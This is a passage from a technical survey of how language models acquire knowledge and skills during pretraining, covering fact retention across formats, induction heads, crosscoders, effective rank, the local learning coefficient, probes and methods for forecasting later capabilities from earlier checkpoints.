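| What the test required | 494B tokens, same text repeated | 494B tokens, paraphrases | 1.5T tokens, same text repeated | 1.5T tokens, paraphrases |
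|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| The meaning in new words | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Combining facts | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

At the later checkpoint, the model forgot paraphrased facts more slowly on all three tests, but at the earlier one, paraphrasing did not slow forgetting. At a still earlier checkpoint, at 168 billion tokens, the scores were too unstable to estimate most of the rates. The benefit of paraphrasing seems to depend on the stage of training, at least in this one small model.

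It is less clear whether later checkpoints are worse at learning new facts. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) approached the question by training checkpoints from different stages on text from new fields. It argues that a model draws on fewer of its memory vectors as pretraining continues, so new facts keep overwriting the same ones. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite trend when they regularly replaced the people in their synthetic data, as new people became easier to learn over time. Their small models first had to learn how to recall any fact at all, which might explain the difference. (Forgetting during fine-tuning is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

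### One fact in six formats

A model that has learned a fact may not be able to use it in every kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. It tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. A fact counted as available if the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6. On a four-option question, this threshold is equivalent to an unadjusted probability of 0.70.

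If the model kept one copy of each fact for all purposes, a fact should become available in a new format as soon as it is available in another format and the model can use the new one. Elhelo and colleagues treated a format as usable from the first checkpoint where a quarter of the facts were available in it. The token counts below assume about 4.2 million tokens per step.

| Format | Usable from | Facts available by the expected date |
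|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | Step 70,000 (290B tokens) | 31.9% |
| Filling in a blank | Step 70,000 (290B tokens) | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 (360B tokens) | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 (415B tokens) | 72.3% |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | Step 868,000 (3.6T tokens) | 41.9% |
| True or false | End of training on long texts | 65.3% |

Overall, 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format missed the expected date. The figure for a 32B model was 50.3%, but it fell to 33.5% with a stricter threshold of 0.8, which left fewer combinations to test.

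These results show that facts don't become available in all formats at once, but they are weaker evidence that the model stores separate copies. A format counts as usable even though three quarters of the facts may still be unavailable in it, so the model could know a fact and still be learning the format. A fact that arrives just one checkpoint late, or about 59 billion tokens, also counts as a miss. The timing alone therefore doesn't establish that the copies are separate, though Elhelo and colleagues also support their view with experiments on the model's weights.

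Excluding true-or-false questions, facts that the model could already write out became available in another format on time in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts it could only pick from given options. Picking an answer requires less knowledge because rejecting the alternatives may be enough. A multiple-choice curve can therefore overstate how many facts the model could write unaided.

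The model also lost some facts. The researchers excluded 62 combinations because, by the expected date, the model could no longer retrieve the fact in any other format.

### Facts stated in the prompt

A model also has to use facts that appear only in its prompt. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", it could find Bob's food by looking for his name or by looking for the second fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested which method ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B used.

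Zhou measured how the model's internal state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, then repeated the measurement with the two facts in reverse order. The two changes should point in the same direction (a similarity of +1) if the state represents the person, and in opposite directions (−1) if it represents the order of mention. The similarity was +0.98 at 5 billion tokens and −0.61 at 42 billion, when the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

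The model had therefore begun to organise facts by order of mention before it could reliably answer questions about them. Zhou found the same organisation in finished Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but the evidence of when it forms comes only from OLMo 2. The prompts were short lists of simple facts, so the timing may differ for longer documents.

### Using the findings to check a new run

These results differ in how far they generalise:

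| Pattern | Where researchers have seen it | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, then longer sequences | Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba and RWKV | Dates, and how far the model moves away from frequency |
| Correct word forms improve early, then level off | Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Results on single prompts, by size and seed |
| A plateau before facts about individuals | Small models trained on invented biographies | Length, by number of people and repetition |
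| Facts available in some formats before others | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | The gap, by format and threshold |
| Early grammatical errors that last | One OPT model trained on 100 million words | Unknown for longer runs |

If a new transformer doesn't follow the first pattern, its data or evaluation code probably has a fault. A departure from the last pattern would mean little. A departure from the order of simple and composite tasks, discussed under emergence points, would be moderately informative, because that order was similar across four model families but depended on an absolute threshold.

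Comparisons between rows need care, because each row has its own criterion. In Olmo 3 7B, word forms levelled off by 100 billion tokens, while a quarter of the tested facts became available in sentence completion only at about 290 billion. This gap suggests that grammar comes first, but it may also reflect the criteria, since the grammar test only compared the probabilities of two forms, while the factual test required a high probability for one answer.

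### Comparison with children

Comparing a model with children at a single point gives little evidence about whether they develop alike. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews two methods that compare whole developmental trajectories. MetaEval combines results from many infant experiments into a curve of ability against age, then gives a model similar tests after training on different amounts of speech, which stand in for age. DevBench compares a model's responses with those of children of different ages, item by item.

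Models and infants can develop differently even when some of their results look similar. In one study that Räsänen describes, models trained on English or French audiobooks were better at telling apart the sounds of their own language, as infants are. But the models also kept improving on foreign sounds, whereas infants usually get worse. Part of that difference may come from the tests, since the researchers tested the models on every foreign contrast and infant studies use a selected few. When the researchers replaced the audiobooks with recordings from children's homes, the advantage for the native language disappeared, and changes to the model restored only part of it.

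A model's input also corresponds only loosely to an infant's age. Models often train on the same recordings several times, and no caregiver adjusts the speech to what the model has learned so far. Räsänen leaves out models trained on text. Comparing these with infants is even harder because text is already divided into units, which infants have to find in continuous sound.

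## Measuring changes inside the model

Two checkpoints that both score at chance, or both at the ceiling, may still differ internally. The models in the biographies experiment, for example, changed internally while their scores were on a plateau. Researchers look for such changes in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Each layer in turn adds to a token's activation, and the readout turns the result into a prediction.

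### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalski", and "Anna" appears again later. A model with an induction head will give "Kowalski" a high probability, even if its training data never included that name. If each name is one token, two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The activation at "Kowalski" now records that "Anna" came just before.
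2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Anna" finds the token whose record matches "Anna". It attends to that token, "Kowalski", and raises its probability as the next token.

The second head needs what the first one wrote, so a standard model with only one layer can't do this.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for these heads with random tokens, so that knowledge of real word pairs couldn't help. For n random tokens followed by an exact copy, a head's prefix-matching score is:

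score = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention the head gives to token j when it processes token i. The earlier copy of token i is at position i − n, so the formula measures attention to the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores 1. With 25 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies and averaged over ten sequences. Their appendix describes the target as the token before the earlier copy, but the mechanism requires the token after it, so this detail is worth checking when reimplementing the test.

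The score has no natural cutoff. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and that some reached 0.98. Plotting each head's score across checkpoints is more informative than counting the heads above a threshold.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed over the same period. Pythia models reach those token counts between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, and only one public checkpoint falls in that range.

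Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. In the first, the researchers changed the design so that each head could match on a mixture of a token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. In the second, they removed heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

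The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, so the argument there depends mostly on timing. Something else that forms in the same window, such as a general ability to combine layers, could explain both changes.

The new heads also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs", and "Potter" follows the third. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted another "Dursley". A model's score on some questions can therefore fall because the model has gained a useful mechanism.

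### How a crosscoder follows features

The prefix-matching score works because researchers already knew which mechanism to test for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. This small network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most, such as texts with plural nouns.

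Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint make it hard to follow a feature through training. Feature 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next, and, as He and colleagues point out, dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint θ and record the activation a^θ(x) of each token x at one layer.
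2. Combine these activations into one list of feature values for the token, most of them zero: f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc). The function σ sets weak values to zero.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activation from that shared list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint: â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ.
4. Train the crosscoder to make the rebuilt activations accurate while using few features.
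5. For each feature, plot the length of its direction at each checkpoint. This length, the decoder norm, measures how strongly the feature is present.

If a checkpoint lacks a feature, including that feature makes the reconstructed activation less accurate and adds to the penalty for using features. Training therefore shrinks that feature's direction vector at that checkpoint to nearly zero.

He and colleagues warn that the height of a feature's curve isn't meaningful, though its shape is, because multiplying all of one feature's norms by the same factor can leave the fit unchanged. A norm of 0.8 for one feature and 0.4 for another doesn't make the first twice as strong. Dividing each curve by its own maximum before applying a cutoff is safer.

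### What crosscoders found

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to activations from a middle layer of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, the features' directions turned by nearly 90 degrees. A tool fitted to the activations at step 512 would therefore probably fail at step 2,000, even for a feature present at both steps.

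Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of about 66% for a feature that formed after step 1,000, because 11 of the checkpoints came before then. Another language model rated the complexity of a sample of 100 features. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. This may be because the two studies measured different things. A single head can copy any token, whereas each induction feature had to meet a strict rule about when it was active at one layer.

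Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's performance. On three simple tasks, they estimated how much each of the 98,304 features in the smaller model's dictionary contributed to the right answer. They then removed either the top features or all the others. At checkpoints across training, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first in training, and features marking the end of the intervening phrase came later. Three different features were the largest contributor at different checkpoints, so the model kept doing the task but changed how it did it.

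Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared checkpoints in pairs and groups of three, chosen where accuracy or activations changed most:

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | When accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | About 4B |
| OLMo 1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | About 33B |
| BLOOM 1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | About 55B |

They measured a feature's effect on subject–verb agreement by how much setting it to zero would favour the wrong verb:

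m = ln p(wrong) − ln p(correct)
effect = m without the feature − m with it

If the right verb has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, m is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. If removing a feature makes both probabilities 0.4, m becomes 0, so the feature's effect is 1.1. To show when a feature matters, its share at each checkpoint is the size of its effect there divided by the sum of its effect sizes at all the checkpoints compared. At 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a detector for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, while a detector for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

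These shares can mislead for the same reason as relative thresholds. A feature with effects of 0.001, 0 and 0 at three checkpoints gets a share of 1 at the first, although it hardly matters there. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting features with large effects before comparing their shares.

In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but inside the model, detectors for grammatical classes continued to replace detectors for particular word pieces. Similarly, BLOOM's accuracy was about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their most important features. Hindi shared mainly punctuation detectors with the others.

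Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn, so the causal evidence is less direct than the word "effect" suggests. They acknowledge that such estimates don't guarantee causation, although they checked the method with removal experiments. Replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss, usually by less than 0.2, so the dictionary leaves out some of what the model uses.

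### Effective rank and three phases

A cheaper approach ignores individual features and measures how many directions the activations use overall. The researcher runs thousands of texts through a checkpoint, collects the activation of each text's last token, and calculates how much these activations vary along each of their main directions. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank, or RankMe, is:

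RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* followed this measure in OLMo 2 and Pythia models. The loss fell almost continuously, but the rank went through three phases:

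- In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was rising, the rank collapsed and the models produced repetitive text.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, it grew two- to threefold. The models' probabilities came to match the statistics of short word sequences most closely near the end of this phase.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, variation became concentrated in fewer directions. Most of the gain on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase, while accuracy on the science questions in SciQ rose in both of the last two.

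The sequence may continue, since OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its training run. In one 8B model, the rank also rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

The researchers describe these links to ability as mainly correlational. They reproduced the phases in a very simple model, where the only conditions needed were uneven token frequencies and fewer activation dimensions than vocabulary entries. When they removed either condition, the compression phase disappeared. The phases may therefore reflect next-token training in general, in which case they can't show which skill a model is learning.

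Another experiment shows that directions with little variance can still be important. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 97% to 15.5% when the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, but it was still 96.6% when they removed only those ten.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the weights instead of the activations. It measures how tightly the loss constrains them. For a model with two weights and a loss of w_1² + w_2², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is just w_1², the second weight can change freely. The settings with a loss below ε then form a strip of width 2√ε, and the same change in ε makes its area only ten times smaller. In general, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so λ is 1 in the first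 case and ½ in the second.

A lower coefficient means that the weights can move in more ways without raising the loss. *Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as a measure of a solution's complexity. Two solutions with equal loss can differ in complexity, so the coefficient might reveal a change that the loss curve doesn't show.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large model. The standard estimate, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) sets out, samples weights near the checkpoint by taking small noisy steps while pulling them back towards the starting point:

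λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the loss affects the sampling. The result depends on n, β and the strength of the pull. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, but weights from the middle of training usually aren't.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages. Researchers have since applied it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) identifies three gaps in that work. Researchers had no independently known mechanism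 to check the results against, had no standard for how far the sampling may move the weights, and had not shown that the estimate adds anything to Fisher information, an older measure of how important each weight is.

### Which measures move before behaviour

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared five measures on the same training runs. The models had between 405,000 and 85 million weights and learned eight simple tasks, like those in Billa's study of emergence dates, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a skill as having emerged when accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row. The runs produced 120 emergence events, though Billa counts only about 40 as independent.

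Billa shifted the curve of changes in each measure against the curve of changes in behaviour and used the shift that gave the best match to decide which changed first. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

| Measure | What it tracks | Moved before behaviour | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by activations | 86% | 1 s |
| Fisher effective rank | Spread of gradients on a task's examples | About 62% | 85 s |
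| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across the training data | About 50% | 15 s |
| Hessian | Overall curvature of the loss | 17% | 30 s |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss near the weights | 0 of 24 cases | 11 s |

The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases and after it in one. Billa contrasts this with the work of Hoogland and colleagues, where the coefficient changed first, and suggests that learning many tasks at once explains the difference. The Hessian usually changed after behaviour did, and it combined all the tasks, so it couldn't show which one was changing.

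RankMe had an advantage because Billa calculated it on each task's own examples. It also collapsed within the first 200 steps in every model, so the collapse would precede any skill that developed thousands of steps later. Part of its lead may therefore have little to do with the particular skill.

The lead was also less consistent in larger models. In the model with 25 million weights, RankMe moved first in 25% of cases overall but in 75% of cases on the four hard tasks. These figures can't both be right if they count the same tasks, because the hard tasks are half of the total, and 75% of half is 37.5%. Early RankMe values separated easy tasks from hard ones. But when two tasks swapped order between model sizes, these values predicted the swap only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

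The results did not carry over well to real language models. In Pythia 160M and 410M, RankMe collapsed early on all seven sets of test prompts, as in the small models. After that, it lagged behaviour in the 160M model and gave mixed results in the 410M. In Pythia 2.8B, arithmetic changes abruptly around step 65,000, but RankMe fell steadily on all seven sets, with no distinctive change for arithmetic. Some sets had as few as 16 prompts, so better ones might reveal more. On this evidence, though, a change in RankMe is a reason to test a checkpoint more closely, and it doesn't identify the skill to test. (The next section covers forecasts built on internal signs.)

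### Present but not used

Researchers often look for information inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as singular or plural, from the model's activations. If the probe predicts the label accurately, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to produce its answers.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions of Pythia models came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 in the 410M model and step 128 in the 1B model, then moved away from them. Probes could still recover those frequencies from the activations long afterwards.

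They also proposed Concept Energy, a measure based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. It compares the share of this gradient that lies along a probe's directions with the share expected for random directions, then subtracts the same comparison for a probe trained on random labels. A high value means that small changes in the probe's directions would affect the loss more than usual.

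For subject–verb agreement in the 410M model, the probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. Accuracy on the grammar test rose fastest later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The probe's early success may reflect a shortcut rather than internal progress that precedes the change in behaviour. The last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number 85% of the time, and the probe beat that baseline only after about 1,000 steps.

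The order of events also depends on how researchers date them. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 concepts in the 410M model and nine of 12 in the 1B model. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that step came first for only four concepts in each model. They state that the measure doesn't show whether a model uses a concept.

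To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher could replace the "plural" value in the activation with the "singular" one and check whether "are" becomes "is". Changing a random direction by the same amount provides a control, and testing the model on a few unrelated tasks will show whether the change has damaged it more generally.

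Removal alone can overstate or understate a head's role in a task. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head may disrupt later layers even if the head had no role in the task. A second head may also do the same job, so that removing either one has little effect. Removing both together can reveal this overlap.

Repeating the intervention at several checkpoints shows when the model starts to use a feature, which may be later than when a probe first finds it. Researchers should score the answer on a continuous scale, such as the difference in log-probability between the two verbs. If a checkpoint can't do the task at all, removing a feature can't reduce its performance. The researcher then has to supply the missing part, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns from later in training, and see whether the rest of the model can already use it.

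## Forecasting later capabilities from earlier checkpoints

Halfway through a training run, a developer may want to know what the model would score on a coding test today, what it will score at the end of the run, and whether it will ever do something it can't yet do at all. Researchers call all three "prediction", but they are different problems. The developer can estimate today's score with a shortcut and check the estimate by running the test. To forecast the final score, the developer can extend a curve that has already begun to rise. If an ability hasn't appeared yet, there is no curve to extend, so the developer needs some other sign that it is coming.

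### Estimating today's score

Tests that require written answers are slow because the model has to generate every token. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, skip this step with a probe that reads the model's activations:

1. At one checkpoint, the model answers each training question eight times, and the researcher records the share of correct answers.
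2. The researcher runs each question through the model once, without generating an answer, and keeps the activations H_k from every layer k.
3. A small transformer learns to predict the share of correct answers from those activations. Its state at layer k is Z_k = Decoder_k(Z_{k−1} + W_k H_k), where W_k is a learned matrix that converts the large model's activations to the probe's size.
4. At a later checkpoint, the model reads the test questions once and the probe predicts its success on each.

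The probe's accuracy is given as AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model usually gets right than to one the model usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. For Olmo 3 7B at step 800,000, the probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval. A fit based on the model's loss on each question scored 0.58.

The probe seems to rank questions almost as well at later checkpoints as at the one it was trained on. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, where a probe trained at step 1.4 million scored 0.778. AUROC measures only this ranking, so a probe that had merely learned which questions are hard would keep a high AUROC without detecting any change in the model.

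A test by Liu and colleagues, which added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint, suggests that this is part of what happens. At the higher noise level, the checkpoint's true average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's estimate also fell, which could reveal the damage, but only from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third of the real drop. The probe's AUROC was still 0.76.

The probe saves time only from the twelfth checkpoint onwards, because preparing it took 8.4 hours, 5.9 to collect answers and 2.5 to train it. After that, it took 0.05 hours per checkpoint, compared with 0.78 for generating and marking the answers. The gain is larger for models that reason at length, where the probe was 232 times as fast and made up for its preparation time after nine evaluations.

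With the same total compute over 50 checkpoints, a developer could instead test each one on 2% of the questions. On MMLU, the probe's error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 2% sample. The comparison is less meaningful on small tests, since 2% of the 64 HumanEval problems is only about one problem. An adaptive test using the same compute would be a stronger baseline.

The early probe that Liu and colleagues describe as forecasting later performance needs the later checkpoint's activations, so it can't predict a checkpoint's performance before that checkpoint exists.

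### How often curves can be extended

The traditional way to extrapolate a score links two fitted curves, one from compute F to loss and one from loss to score:

loss ≈ α F^−β + γ

score ≈ a · σ(b(loss − l_0)) + c

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), and the other letters are constants fitted to smaller or earlier models.

Loss often fails to predict task scores reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

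Small choices of method could also change a study's conclusions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but rose steadily in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways.

The 39% figure comes from one study's tasks and models and describes trends across separate models rather than within one training run, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the irregular tasks might also look regular with better data. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too close together, but did show one in another study with a wider range of losses. The figure is a good reason to check each task before extrapolating, as Lourie and colleagues recommend.

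The first curve is more dependable, but forecasts from it can also fail. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they could not recover a usable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A failed forecast may therefore reflect badly tuned small models. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow as the curve is extrapolated further.

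### Extrapolating ability instead of the score

*Item Response Scaling Laws* replaces the score with the ability estimate from item response theory. It assumes that ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then converts ability into a score using each question's difficulty z_j and discrimination d_j:

θ ≈ a · log F + b

score ≈ (1/N) Σ_j σ(d_j(θ − z_j))

Suppose a test has two questions, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and discriminations of 1, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to ability. A model at ability 0 has an expected score of 31%, which is forecast to rise to 50% with ten times as much compute and 69% with a hundred times. The mix of questions determines the curve's shape, so the researcher needs to fit only a and b for a new series of models.

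Truong, Tu and colleagues tested this on 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion weights, trained on 25 data mixtures. They scored each question by the probability the model gave to the correct option, instead of marking it right or wrong. They used five mixtures to calibrate the questions. For the other 20, they used the method to predict from smaller models which mixture would give the best 1B model, with 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks. That is 500 of 37,682 questions, a reduction of 98.7%, though they report 99.9%.

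On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the method ranked the mixtures about as well as the traditional approach using all the questions, and on four others it did better. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The researchers attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty, with a standard deviation of only 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. They also call these benchmarks extremely noisy, but Heineman and colleagues found that HellaSwag had a high signal-to-noise ratio in models of about 1.5 billion weights.

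This reduces the work needed for extrapolation, but it doesn't solve the problem that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. If every question's discrimination is positive, the predicted score can only move in one direction as compute grows, so the formula can't fit a task on which models get worse before they get better, however many questions the researcher asks.

The method can use easy questions to forecast results on hard ones. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy predicted the curve on ARC Challenge well. But the method requires other models' answers to the hard questions to estimate how difficult those questions are, so it can't predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

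### Forecasts from the run's own history

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts scores with a small network trained on the learning curves of 144 earlier runs, rather than with a chosen formula. The network takes a new run's scores over the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and forecasts the remaining scores.

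Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to the loss. The curve had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the true future loss. Most of the network's improvement over the curve came from using the run's earlier scores, and about a tenth came from the token probabilities. The network also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

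Some scores hardly change, so an average error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds. On SocialIQA, always guessing the average from earlier runs was off by only 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the network. On BoolQ, the same guess was off by 7.0 points and the network by 5.3. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time.

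Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for an early signal specific to the task. They run a written solution through the model and measure how well the model predicts it, for example how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five. A model that can't solve the problem may still predict the solution's tokens well.

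The new measure used Olmo 3 7B checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten benchmarks. Its average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. However, it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. With only one training run and one end point per task, a few unusually accurate or inaccurate predictions can decide the comparison. The benchmarks were also ordinary multiple-choice tests, so the result doesn't show that the method can forecast performance on hard reasoning tasks.

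### Fine-tuning as an early sign

In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when a model would rise above chance using only checkpoints that were still at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker checkpoints, and that more fine-tuning data moved its appearance earlier still. They described the score at pretraining loss L by a flat line with a bend at loss E:

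score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

They then fitted how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (ln D)^m + C

Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt gives the predicted loss at which the model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3B OpenLLaMA model and checked it against 7B and 13B models. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. How far ahead the law could forecast varied by benchmark. On MMLU, the first successful model had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

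They also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model that large to test the forecast on. The predicted starting point was only about 0.15 lower in loss than the 70B model, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success on the other tasks, would be two thirds of that gap.

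Snell and colleagues could not tell whether the method works because fine-tuning speeds up a change that pretraining would have made anyway or because it brings out something already in the model. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning may have partly taught the models the multiple-choice format. Larger models were also known to have learned all four tasks, so the study can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

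### Forecasting one run from an internal precursor

Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia that two runs with the same model size, data and settings can learn the same thing at different times, so a forecast for a training recipe can be wrong for a particular run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), by Gunner Levi Howe, tries to forecast each run separately. Its sole author is independent, and it covers only small models and a single ability whose mechanism was already known.

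Howe tested whether copying by induction heads, which depend on an earlier previous-token head, can be forecast. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Copying counted as having emerged when a model showed an advantage of at least 2 nats (the unit of the loss) on repeated text at two tests in a row. The alarm meant to predict this went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

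| Signal | Rank correlation with arrival time | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not given |

The precursor and the loss both ranked the runs in almost the right order. The precursor did so about 15% of the run before copying emerged, but the loss did so only as copying was emerging, even though Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a measure can forecast a capability, because the measure may only detect the capability as it emerges.

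Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the arrival time in all 15 others. The 30 arrival times ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, so a forecast based only on the recipe would have needed an interval about 1,750 steps wide to cover them all. Using the precursor narrowed the interval to about a sixth of that width.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

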